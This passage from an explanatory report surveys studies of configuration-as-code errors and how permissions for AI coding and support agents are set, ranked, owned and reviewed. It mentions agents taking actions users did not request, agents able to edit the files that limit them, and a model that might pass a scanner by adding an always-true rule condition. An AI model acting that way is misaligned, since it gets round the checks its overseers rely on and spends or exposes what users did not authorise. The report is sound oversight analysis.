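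Of the 719, 92 were security defects, and 76 of those concerned access control, which covers accounts with too few rights as well as too many. Only 9 of the 92 exposed data to people who shouldn't have seen it, while 63 made some operation go wrong. This probably reflects how developers discover defects more than which ones are common. Someone files a report when an account with too few rights fails at its job, but an account with too many rights would enter the data only if somebody happened to notice it.

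Zhang and colleagues also ran eight scanners on the files. Four had rules for access control, but only one found any of the 76 access-control defects, and its recall was 2%. None of the eight had an average precision above 28%. The precision figures are too low because any alert outside the list of 719 counted as false, even if it pointed to a real problem nobody had reported. This doesn't affect the recall figure.

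Ghorab and colleagues took some of their counts from Datree and kube-score, two of the scanners that found no access-control defects. Their counts of access misconfigurations therefore probably cover general patterns, such as a setting that lets a program gain extra privileges, and are unlikely to include cases where a file gives a particular person or program the wrong rights.

### When the file and the running system differ

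In March 2023, Reddit was down for five hours. Zhang and colleagues trace the outage to a network setting that selected machines by a label containing the word "master". Kubernetes 1.24 had made that label obsolete, so the setting sent traffic to a destination that didn't exist. Because the error came from a change in Kubernetes, a text diff of the settings file could have shown no edit.

In another 52 of the 719 defects, a setting didn't take effect because the system never applied it or something else overrode it. Since nothing crashes, engineers usually find these defects by querying the running system by hand. Zhang and colleagues wrote a scanner for one version of this mistake, a fixed value typed into a template that should read the value from a settings file. Developers confirmed 21 cases. At the shop, the support manager could raise the refund limit to $250 in the settings file, get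 the change approved and merged, and never learn that the template still contained $100.

For *Inside Job* (2025), Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues installed 287 open-source applications on Kubernetes and compared each application's configuration files with what it did when it ran. They found 634 network misconfigurations in 259 of the applications. In 241 cases, the application had no active rules on which programs may connect to which. In 188, it had an open port (a numbered entry point for network traffic) that its files didn't list.

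A scanner that only reads configuration files can't find a port that the files don't list. Kubernetes doesn't enforce the list of ports, which Bufalino and colleagues call "purely documentative", but administrators may trust it and even generate their network rules from it. The files for one widely used data-processing program listed three ports, but when the program ran, it opened only two of those and another with a random number. In other cases, an administrator's strict network rule had no effect because it covered a program that used the host machine's network directly, where such rules don't apply.

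All 209 applications that two companies had packaged for others to reuse had at least one misconfiguration, compared with 39% of those that organizations had packaged for their own use. Bufalino and colleagues think that people who share packages choose broad functionality over strict defaults because they want the packages to work in many settings.

### What teams use policy as code for

A policy engine can reject a bad file before software builds a server from it, so policy as code ought to prevent some of these mistakes. Foalem and colleagues sorted a sample of 373 policy files from the 399 repositories they studied by purpose. A language model proposed the labels, and researchers reviewed them. The main purpose of 65.4% of the files was security, such as restricting who may use a resource or refusing unsafe settings. Another 21.3% dealt with compliance, such as naming standards and required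 labels.

Foalem and colleagues present policy as code as a way to reduce misconfiguration, but they studied only how projects use it. They did not compare the number of mistakes in projects with and without such rules, or before and after a project adopted them. Many of the rules may never have been used in a live system, since 37% of the repositories were tutorials, demonstrations or other documentation, and only 12% were applications.

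Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, scanned 812 open-source Terraform projects for recommended security settings. Access restrictions were the most widely adopted, and encryption of stored data was the most neglected. The study measured adoption rather than repair, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the low repair rate for access in the Helm charts, because projects may usually get access right but rarely fix it when they get it wrong.

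Verdet and colleagues also found that projects with more stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, followed more of the recommended practices. A single scan can't show why. Popular projects may attract more people who spot mistakes, or careful developers may produce software that becomes popular. For some settings, projects seem to follow the recommended practice partly because it is the cloud provider's default.

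### The case in favor

The clearest reported gains from infrastructure as code are in speed. Rahman and colleagues relay that NASA cut a patching process from several days to 45 minutes, and that Turkey's stock exchange cut application deployment from about ten days to an hour. These before-and-after comparisons measure time, not mistakes. Faster patching still improves security, because servers spend less time with a known vulnerability.

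Files also make setup repeatable. An engineer who configures 50 servers by hand may skip a step on one of them, while a script takes the same steps on all 50. A mistake in the script is therefore repeated on every server. Saavedra and Ferreira blame bugs in such scripts for an outage of GitHub's system for looking up network addresses.

Facebook's system shows what else becomes possible. Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, describe how the company handled thousands of configuration changes a day from thousands of engineers. It kept the settings in Git, and each change went through up to four checks:

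1. Software tests the new values against rules that engineers have written for them.
2. A colleague reviews the change, as for program code.
3. If the change affects the parts of the site that users see, automated tests run on a separate copy.
4. A canary test applies the change to a small group of servers first, for example 20 and then a few thousand. It compares them with servers that still have the old settings, and the change fails if, say, people on the new settings click noticeably less.

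The canary test took about 10 minutes. After that, a change reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds, so a mistake that passed all the checks would also spread quickly.

Most of this would be impractical if engineers changed live servers through a web page. Software can test a change in advance only if it receives the change in a form it can read. An ACM Queue article on Facebook's practice recommends simple checks for the kinds of typing mistake that Cedar's validator catches. An article in Communications of the ACM explains that engineers can also quickly roll back to the last version that worked when the configuration system is backed by version control.

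It is harder to tell how many incidents the system prevented. According to a BestHub summary of Facebook's account, 16% of high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration management. In one, an engineer ignored a failed canary test and caused crashes. Without a comparable figure from before the system existed, we can't tell whether 16% is an improvement. Even a fall in the percentage might only mean that other kinds of incidents had become more common.

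Keeping settings in files doesn't guarantee that the checks run. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer describes spending several years extending one protection mechanism to more of the company's changes. Meta still relies on canary tests, and its *Trust But Canary* (2026) argues that safeguards matter more now that AI helps developers work faster.

### The missing comparison

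None of these studies includes servers that people managed by hand, so the 46,600 smells don't show that infrastructure as code made servers less safe. Some hand-managed servers surely have weak passwords and open ports too, but there is no file for a researcher to download and scan. Researchers could count the errors in infrastructure as code only because engineers had written the settings down and, in most of these studies, published them.

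Finding many errors in the files doesn't show that the files reduced mistakes, because someone still has to fix what a scan finds. In the Helm charts, developers left 79% of the scanners' findings in place. Files may also create mistakes that would not occur otherwise, such as a fixed value in a template or a weak default that hundreds of teams copy from the same package.

Counts per file also don't measure how many machines a mistake affects. A faulty script counts as one file whether it configures a single test machine or 10,000 servers. Someone working by hand might make more mistakes in total, each affecting one server.

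A better study would measure running systems instead of files, because running systems can be inspected however they were configured. Bufalino and colleagues' method of checking which ports are open would work equally well on a server set up by hand. A large company moving its teams to infrastructure as code could choose at random which teams moved first, then compare open ports, excess privileges and outages between those teams and the ones still waiting. Until somebody does this, the claim that versioned files reduce mistakes rests mostly on the plausible benefits of repeatable setup, automatic checks and rollback.

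### What carries over to agent permissions

Excess permissions are likely to be as persistent for agents as for servers. If the refund agent is also allowed to change delivery addresses but never needs to, no customer or employee will complain. The shop can't rely on errors to reveal such a permission, so it would have to check for unused permissions on a schedule, or give each one an expiry date so that somebody has to renew it.

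As with infrastructure code, an agent's policy files probably won't always match what the running system enforces. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, allows every action if a developer forgets to load the policies, however strict the files in the repository are. Rereading the policy file would not reveal this problem, so the shop could regularly send a test request for a $600 refund on a dummy order through the real gateway and check that the engine refuses it. The shop should also be wary of permission files copied from a tutorial or a shared template, which may allow too much because their authors wanted the example to work for everyone.

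Scanners will be less useful for agent permissions than for servers, because the right value for many important limits depends on the business. An empty password is wrong almost everywhere, but a refund limit of $250 could be sensible for a shop that sells kettles and far too high for one that sells pencils. A scanner can still catch structural mistakes, such as a permit rule with no conditions.

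AI can fix many such mistakes, but a clean scan is then weaker evidence that the configuration is right. Ghorab and colleagues had language models repair Kubernetes files, with a program to enforce the official format. The best model, GPT-5.4, corrected 98.6% of the misconfigurations, meaning that the file was valid and the scanners no longer reported a problem. They caution that this doesn't guarantee that the application still behaves as intended. Similarly, if a scanner requires every refund rule to have a condition, a model could pass the scan by adding one that is always true.

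Canary tests suit agents in principle. The shop could apply the $250 limit to 1% of conversations and monitor the results. But it may not discover a fraudulent refund for weeks, whereas Facebook could judge a change by clicks, which shift within minutes. Customer satisfaction could also be a misleading measure, because it would probably rise with a higher refund limit, especially among customers committing fraud. The shop would need to track the money paid out per conversation too.

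Rollback is also less useful here, because reverting the file restores the old limit within seconds but doesn't bring back refunds the agent has already paid. Facebook's servers keep using the last settings they received if the configuration system breaks down, because outdated settings usually do less harm than an outage. The same design could be harmful for refunds. If the manager cut the refund limit from $250 to $50 to stop a fraud and the update never reached the gateway, the agent would go on paying out up to $250 at a time. A gateway that can't confirm it has the current policy should instead send every refund to an employee.

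## Who writes and approves agent permissions in practice?

Excess permissions last because nobody looks for them, so it matters who is responsible for looking. Public repositories show how people write instructions for agents, but they contain few actual permissions, because harnesses also accept permissions from company consoles, personal files and clicks during a session.

### What projects publish

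In *GHAgentFiles*, Cardoen, Mens and Decan collected 401,873 revisions of agent files from 27,717 GitHub repositories, up to July 1, 2026. They started from 165,281 active repositories, so about one in six had such files. The collection covers context files, skills (reusable instructions for one kind of task) and definitions of subagents, which the main agent can hand work to.

The dataset does not cover permission settings. The ten most common section headings in the context files include "project overview", "architecture" and "testing", but none concerns security or permissions. The dataset lists the author and committer of each revision, but not who reviewed or approved the change. To study approval, a researcher would have to match the revisions to their pull requests.

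Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, looked more widely. They searched 32,564 software projects for eight ways to configure a coding agent and found at least one in 2,853 of them. Five of the eight were:

| Kind of configuration | Repositories | Share of the 2,853 |
|---|---|---|
| Context files | 2,586 | 90.6% |
| Settings, which can include permissions | 290 | 10.2% |
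| Skills | 158 | 5.5% |
| Subagents | 131 | 4.6% |
| Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points | 42 | 1.5% |

The 90.6% figure for context files quoted earlier comes from this survey and covers only projects that had already configured an agent. Among all 32,564 projects, the figure is 8%.

Even the count of 290 repositories with settings files may overstate how many publish permissions. A settings file can contain just a choice of model, and the search also matched personal settings files that somebody had committed.

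Context files can state limits on agents in prose, but few seem to. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) classified the instructions in context files and found that 14.5% addressed security and 62.3% explained how to build and run the software. They treat security mainly as a quality of the code that agents write, so the share that limits what agents can do may be even lower.

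Researchers can miss limits on agents if they look only at headings. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) found only six main headings about security in 155 AGENTS.md files. But sections on coding conventions also contained prohibitions, such as a rule never to commit directly to the main branch. To review every limit, a security team would have to read the whole file.

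Context files may be hard to read. The median file for Claude Code scored 16.6 on a standard readability scale, about the level of a dense legal document. Newspapers score 60 to 70, and higher scores mean easier text. The formula penalizes long words and sentences, so file names and commands probably make these files look harder to read than they are.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched for permission limits directly. Of 6,145 agent configuration files, only 31 declared any, or 0.5%. By comparison, 33% of the GitHub Actions workflows in the same study did. (Workflows are files that define automatic jobs, such as running the tests after each change.)

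The 0.5% figure is weak. It comes from a text-matching program that produced 37 matches, 6 of them wrong, and nobody has measured how many declarations it missed. Most of the 6,145 files are probably prose, where a formal permission list would be out of place. The files came from only 846 repositories, so a few projects with many files could shift the result. Madatha calls the finding indicative and proposes a tool, Rel(AI)Build, to fill the gap the study describes.

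### Written once, sometimes copied

Madatha also found that 58% of the agent files had exactly one commit, so they had not changed since they were added. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that developers maintain context files through frequent small additions.

Both can be true, because a few files receive many of the edits. Of the 155 AGENTS.md files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues studied, 77 had never changed, while the ten most edited accounted for 37% of the commits. The samples also differ. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues chose projects in which agents were already contributing code. Madatha counted everything in Claude Code's project folder, including skills that people may write once and leave alone.

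Two thirds of Madatha's files were also less than six months old, so they had little time to change. To allow for this, Madatha compared monthly commit rates for files created since January 2024. The median was 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.75 for workflows. These rates include the commit that created the file, which raises the rate most for young files. A four-month-old file that nobody has edited since still has a rate of 0.25. The real difference in how often people revise the two kinds of file is therefore probably larger.

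If a file that grants permissions has only one commit, nobody has withdrawn or narrowed any of those permissions since. This doesn't prove neglect, because the file may have been right the first time.

Madatha found that 10.1% of configuration files are exact copies of a file in an independent repository. But 24,436 of the 30,581 files are workflows, so the 3,075 copies could include anywhere from none to about half of the 6,145 agent files.

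Copying can obscure who wrote a rule because the text is copied without its history. If the shop pastes in another company's agent file, Git's blame feature attributes the lines to the employee who pasted them, who may not know why the original author chose a particular limit.

### Whose setting wins

A coding agent's limits can come from several places at once. If the shop's developers use one to maintain the repository that holds the refund rules, the company, the project and each developer may all have settings for it.

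Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both rank these sources. The order below combines Anthropic's manual with OpenAI's *Config basics* and OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. If two sources give different values for one setting, such as which model to use, the higher one wins:

| Rank | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company-wide settings | Company requirements |
| 2 | Command line, for one session | Company defaults, which users can change during a session |
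| 3 | Personal settings for this project | Command line, then a named profile |
| 4 | Shared project settings | Project settings, if the user trusts the project |
| 5 | Personal settings for all projects | Personal settings |

In Claude Code, a developer's personal file for a project overrides the shared file that colleagues may have reviewed, while in Codex the project's file takes precedence over the personal one. A Codex developer can still override the project's file on the command line.

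Claude Code instead combines the permission lists from all the files, then checks the combined set in its usual order: block, refer to a person, allow. Suppose the project's file requires a person's approval before the agent runs `git push`, which uploads commits to a shared repository. A developer who adds a personal rule allowing `git push` will still get the prompt, because Claude Code checks rules that require approval before rules that allow a command.

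If the project's shared file has no rule about `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public, a developer's personal rule is enough to let the agent run it without asking. An auditor who reads only the shared file can see what the team has blocked, but not everything the agents may do.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a switch that lets a company make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the company's own. Codex merges a company's command rules with everyone else's and applies the strictest decision. The company's rules can require a prompt or forbid a command, but they can't allow one, so an administrator can't use them to widen anyone's permissions.

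Company-wide settings can also fail to apply. Administrators can deliver them to Claude Code in several ways, including through a web console or a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one ordinary setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose a company's security team has installed a file that stops the agent from reading passwords. If the IT department later sets a default model in the web console, which ranks higher, Claude Code stops applying the security team's file. According to Anthropic, it shows no warning, though a status command lists the sources it skipped. Administrators can configure Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

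Codex can also lose company rules that it downloads from OpenAI's service. It keeps a copy of these requirements, but OpenAI says that if the download fails and Codex has no valid copy, it carries on without them. A developer with a bad connection could then run the agent under looser limits than the company intended, unless the company has also installed requirements on the machine.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, keeps less in the repository. It reads instruction files there, but when Galster and colleagues checked its documentation, administrators entered its settings and its connections to outside tools on GitHub's website. Changes made there, or in the web consoles for Claude Code and Codex, would not appear in a diff or pull request in the repository. A company could keep the official text in a repository and paste each approved version into the console, but somebody would have to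 check regularly that the two still match.

### Permissions that no colleague reviews

Developers grant many permissions by clicking an option in a prompt. For example, when Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, it may offer the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The star matches anything that follows, so choosing this option permits every command that starts with "npm test". If the agent has combined several commands, one click can save up to five rules. Claude Code keeps the local file containing these rules out of commits. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

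Codex saves the rule in a file in the developer's home folder, so it can also apply to that person's other projects, whereas Claude Code's saved rule covers a single repository. Codex may also suggest the rule itself, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. The only person who approves a suggested rule is the developer waiting for the agent to finish.

Some permissions are never recorded in a settings file. A developer can loosen a setting on the command line for one session. Claude Code's bypass mode skips permission prompts, though rules that block a tool call still apply. A company can disable this mode.

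Approval can also be automated. A company can require Codex to send approval requests to an automatic reviewer that follows a policy written in prose, and administrators can replace part of that policy with their own text. OpenAI turns on this reviewer for its own staff and also requires Codex to run inside a sandbox. Whoever writes the reviewer's policy then has more influence over what the agent may do than any developer using it, so it would make sense to review that text like any other rule.

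Agents may also be able to edit the files that limit them, so vendors add checks on writes to protected folders and let companies set limits that project files can't override.

### Giving each file an owner

For limits that are in the repository, a company can use GitHub's CODEOWNERS file to decide who must approve a change. The shop's file might look like this:

```
/policies/                       @shop/platform
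/policies/refund-ceiling.cedar   @shop/finance
/.claude/                        @shop/security
AGENTS.md                        @shop/support
CLAUDE.md                        @shop/support
/.github/CODEOWNERS              @shop/security
```

If several lines match a file, GitHub uses the last one, so the platform team owns all the policies except the refund ceiling, which finance owns. The names without a leading slash cover files of that name in every folder. This is useful because agents can read context files from subfolders, where a reviewer may not think to look.

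GitHub assigns owners to whole files, so if the $500 ceiling were one line in a longer Cedar file, the platform team could approve a change to it without asking finance. Moving the ceiling to its own file solves this only if the shop writes it as a forbid rule. If finance owned a permit rule for refunds under $500, the platform team could add a permit rule for refunds under $5,000 in another file, and Cedar would allow a refund that matched either one. A forbid rule against refunds of $500 or more would override both.

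Context files need similar care because many of them only point to another file. Galster and colleagues found about 300 CLAUDE.md files that only referred the agent to AGENTS.md. If the shop had listed an owner for CLAUDE.md alone, anyone with permission to merge could have rewritten the instructions in AGENTS.md without that owner's approval. Cardoen and colleagues also found 1,086 symbolic links, and Git doesn't record a change to a link when somebody edits the file it points to.

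Choosing the owner is harder than configuring GitHub. Four kinds of employee could plausibly own the refund limit:

| Possible owner | What they know | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Which tools the agent needs and how they fail | The cost of a bad refund, and a reason to say no to a permission that would make the work easier |
| Platform team | Which software enforces each rule and whose setting wins | Why the business wants one limit and not another |
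| Security team | How an attacker might misuse a permission | How many honest customers a strict rule would turn away |
| Business owner, such as the finance lead | What the shop can afford to lose and what customers expect | The ability to tell whether the Cedar rule does what they asked |

It makes sense for the developer to write most permission changes, because the developer is the first to notice when the agent can't do something. It also makes sense for someone else to approve them, because a refused tool call inconveniences the developer immediately, while an excessive permission may cause problems for finance months later.

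The business owner is the best person to answer for the refund limit, since the choice between $100 and $250 is about money and customers. If the finance lead can't read Cedar, the platform team could attach a list of sample refunds that would change from refused to allowed. The security team would help most by checking where the refund amount and order date come from, since finance and support are unlikely to.

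If all four people approve every change, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. In Bovens's terms, it would be better to record which question each person answered, so that an auditor knows whom to ask about the amount and whom about the rule that enforces it.

The vendors' products are already designed for several groups to share control, and they settle conflicts in somewhat arbitrary ways. Anthropic lets different teams keep parts of the company policy in separate files on each machine. If two files set different values for the same setting, Claude Code generally uses the one whose file name comes later in the alphabet. OpenAI lets administrators set different requirements for different groups of users. If a developer belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the policy of the group listed first, even where that policy leaves gaps that the other would fill. A company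 using these features would need to decide who controls the file names and the order of the groups.

It is hard to tell from public data how companies divide this work. A commit contains a name and an email address but no job title, so repository studies can't show whether a security specialist or an intern wrote a rule. Open-source projects, unlike many companies, also rarely have a finance department. Robbes and colleagues suggest using committed permission settings to compare projects that give agents a lot of freedom with those that supervise them closely. That comparison wouldn't show who in a company had the authority to choose the settings.

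### Explaining a change

The owner responsible for a limit and any auditor who reviews it need to know why somebody chose it, but often nobody has written the reason down. *Prompting in the Wild* (2025), a study of 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 GitHub repositories, found that developers documented only 21.9% of the changes in their commit messages.

A message can also describe a change without giving the reason for it. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues quote one from the logging program rsyslog: "AI support: Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh". Someone who wants to restore the style check a year later can't tell whether it was slow, broken or unnecessary, so they don't know what problem restoring it might bring back.

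The file format affects where developers can record the reason for a permission rule. Claude Code's settings files use strict JSON, which doesn't allow comments, so the reason has to go in the commit message or pull request. Codex command rules have a "justification" field, so the reason goes with the rule if someone copies it into another repository. One of OpenAI's examples, which requires approval before the agent saves or uploads commits, has the justification "Require review before mutating history."

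Clicked approvals are the least likely to have a reason attached. On most of its permission prompts, Claude Code lets a developer add a comment when approving or refusing a single action, and it passes the comment to the model as guidance. But the options that save a lasting rule have no comment field, even though those are the approvals a developer is most likely to have to explain later.

A useful commit message for the refund limit would be short: "Raise unapproved refunds to $250. Most claims for broken appliances are between $100 and $220, and employees approve nearly all of them. Review in March." The finance lead can check this reasoning before approving the change. If fraud rises in February, the auditor can test it against the shop's records.

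## Do reviewers catch dangerous permission changes?

Someone has to notice what a change does before the finance lead can judge the reason for it. With the edit titled "Stricter check on old orders", that means seeing that a longer ban blocks fewer refunds. The finance lead must then judge whether the shop wants to refund small amounts on old orders, which depends more on customers and fraud than on Cedar. If the shop doesn't, the finance lead has to refuse the change, perhaps while the support manager waits with a queue of angry customers. A reviewer who succeeds at one of these tasks can still fail at the next, and most experiments test only one of them.

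### Noticing flaws in ordinary code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. 105 of them had at least three years of professional programming experience. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security, and they planted one of two flaws in the code each one reviewed. One flaw let an attacker insert database commands into an input, the well-known SQL injection attack. The other flaw was that the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative amount.

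Of the 80 reviewers whose code had the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 (21%) of the other 66 found the unchecked number. SQL injection has a recognizable pattern, but to spot a missing lower limit, a reviewer has to imagine what someone could do with a negative number. The missing limit is closer than SQL injection to a mistake in a refund policy. The shop's Cedar policy has the same gap, since it sets no minimum refund.

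The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 of the original 146 never did.

In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), reviewers got their instructions at the start instead. The 150 participants read 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. The code could write a user's password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

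| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus a checklist of 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its count is 28 of 41.)

Reviewers found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many. The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists made no significant difference, although even the short one pointed to the planted flaws.

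All the code in this experiment was flawed, so the results don't show how often instructed reviewers would object to safe code. The participants in both experiments were volunteers reading unfamiliar code in return for a $5 donation to charity. People who know a system and are responsible for it might do better, but they might also rely on each other too much. One reviewer who missed the outdated method had assumed "there would be some separate security assessment", and the shop's platform team could easily assume the same.

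### Reading an access policy

Permission files differ from program code, and few experiments have tested how well people read them. In the closest experiment, reported in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave AWS access policies to 41 students and software engineers with moderate AWS experience.

One policy contained several narrow statements and a broad one that gave access to every storage folder in the account. Although the participants could read the whole policy, only 25 of the 41 (61%) correctly listed everything it allowed.

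Participants also compared two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 correctly answered that the new version added no access, and only 16 that it removed none. More than half saw changes that weren't there. Because access hadn't increased, the task measured false alarms, not how often reviewers would miss a real increase, which is the more dangerous mistake.

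The participants then repeated both tasks with a tool called PolicySummarizer. It calculates which requests a policy allows, or which requests two versions treat differently, and a language model shortens the result. Software discards the shortened version if it differs too much from the calculated result. With the tool, all 41 participants listed all the access the policy allowed, 39 saw that the new version added no access, and 38 saw that it removed none. Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already read, so practice probably helped. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the three scores to at most about 33, 30 and 29.

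There seems to be no comparable test of how well people read Rego, Cedar or the policies that companies write for agents. Cutler and colleagues found Cedar's policies at least as readable as Rego's, but they call this finding subjective, and they were judging their own language. Cedar may well be easier to read than AWS's JSON, but that might not help with the edit to the refund ban, where every word is simple but the new condition is easy to misread because it sits in a forbid rule.

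### Granting more than someone needs

When an employee complains about a refused request, the administrator knows that the fix will widen access but may find it hard to judge by how much. Xu and colleagues (2017) studied such fixes in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, which is the source of the 38.1% figure for fixes that granted too much. Many of those mistakes came from trial and error. The software gave administrators little information about why it had refused a request, so they tried one change after another until the access worked.

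Xu and colleagues took their cases from online forums and mailing lists, according to Shen, Shan and Zhou's *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*. People tend to post problems they can't solve themselves, so the rate may be lower for routine fixes. The advice they get can also be bad. In one discussion about a web server, the most popular answer was to turn off its access control completely.

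Shen and colleagues tested whether system administrators grant too much access less often when error messages give the reason for a refusal, such as the name of the setting responsible. The 32 administrators in the study worked on six real problems. They made 27 fixes that granted too much access when they saw the software's original messages, and one when they saw messages that gave the reason.

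In another experiment, reported in *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou gave 20 people five real access problems. For each problem, half the participants also received a report listing possible fixes and what other access each would grant. Without the report, 44% of the fixes were insecure, compared with 2% with it. In one problem, a student volunteer needed to see this year's applications to a graduate program. Four of the ten people without the report added the student to the group of admission officers, who could also read financial records. One person with the report made the same mistake after ignoring the list of consequences.

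The improvement was large, and the experiments used real permission settings. The results are also relevant to agent policies, because when no rule permits a request, Cedar refuses it without naming a rule. An employee whose $650 refund fails might raise the general limit to $1,000 when a single exception would have been enough. But the users in both experiments deserved the access they wanted, so the administrators never had to refuse anyone.

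### What a 97% approval rate means

Agents ask for permission so often that people may stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

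An approval rate depends on how many of the requests are safe, so neither number proves that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the dangerous ones.

Researchers can tell these reviewers apart only by planting a request they know is dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and didn't know which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

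The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers may take more care with real projects. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Some of the fall during sessions could be a selection effect, since people who approve everything quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But 13.6% is so low that real developers could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

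The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything, although a rejection may only mean that they prefer a different design. Plans are written in plain language and concern work the users care about. Permission prompts are usually much less informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most permission prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run anything someone has put in the file.

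In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People may therefore save their attention for requests that seem risky, which is sensible if they can tell which ones are. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

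The evidence is thinner for pull requests written with AI. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which these pull requests merged faster, with fewer comments and reviews, than ones people had written alone. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, so this doesn't show that reviewers missed more mistakes. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Both findings concern code in general and may not hold for permission files.

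### Saying yes to a request nobody needed

People may also understand a request and approve it anyway. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

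One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a language model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How people controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 60% |
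| Decided on the actions a model flagged | 54% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Yan put all the late recruits in the third group instead of assigning them at random, and only the difference between the third and first groups held up after a statistical correction. The money was also imaginary, and some of the unrequested actions were reasonable, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which everyone in the third group who was asked allowed.

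The shop's rule that an employee must approve refunds above $100 is an "ask" rule. The employee may be talking to an upset customer, and the refund goes out if they say yes. They don't have to refuse refunds above $500, because the engine blocks those whatever they think. Similarly, if the security team has set a maximum that no pull request may exceed, a reviewer of a policy change doesn't have to argue about it with a colleague who is in a hurry.

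### What could make review work better

The easiest remedy is for the shop to add a question to every pull request on its policy files: "Does this let the agent do anything it couldn't do before?" The 2022 experiment suggests that this could help a great deal, but it tested only a single review of ordinary code. Reviewers may stop noticing the question after fifty pull requests.

A team can also write tests for the cases it wants to prevent and give them plain names, such as "nobody can refund an order more than 30 days old". The employee who edited the ban would have had to change that test as well, and the reviewer would have seen in English which rule the edit broke, instead of just a longer condition in Cedar. The evidence that such tests help reviewers is indirect. The reports in *Multiview* also showed people the consequences of a change, and insecure fixes almost disappeared, but those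 reports covered a wide range of possible requests, not just cases someone had thought of.

Software can compute whether a policy change widens access, so a company could require a second approval only for changes that do. How much work this saves depends on how many changes widen access. Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 pairs of AWS policies, each an original and a deliberately altered copy. In 346 pairs (63%), the altered copy allowed something the original did not. If real edits were similar, most would still need the second approval. But people edit policies for different reasons than researchers do, so the real share could be much lower.

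Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to stricter decisions, either. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the flagged actions approved 46% of the unrequested ones, compared with 40% among those who saw every action. The difference could be due to chance, and both groups spent only about two minutes deciding, hardly long enough for fatigue to set in.

Keeping each change small should make it easier to see what has changed, but reviewers can still miss problems in short code. The programs in the two code review experiments had at most 160 lines, and most reviewers without instructions missed everything except the SQL injection. Splitting one change into five also requires five approvals, so reviewer fatigue could undo some of the gain in clarity.

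AI reviewers don't get tired, and they have done far better than people at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a test (89%). Human testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have stopped 943 (89.6%), almost no improvement over the check alone.

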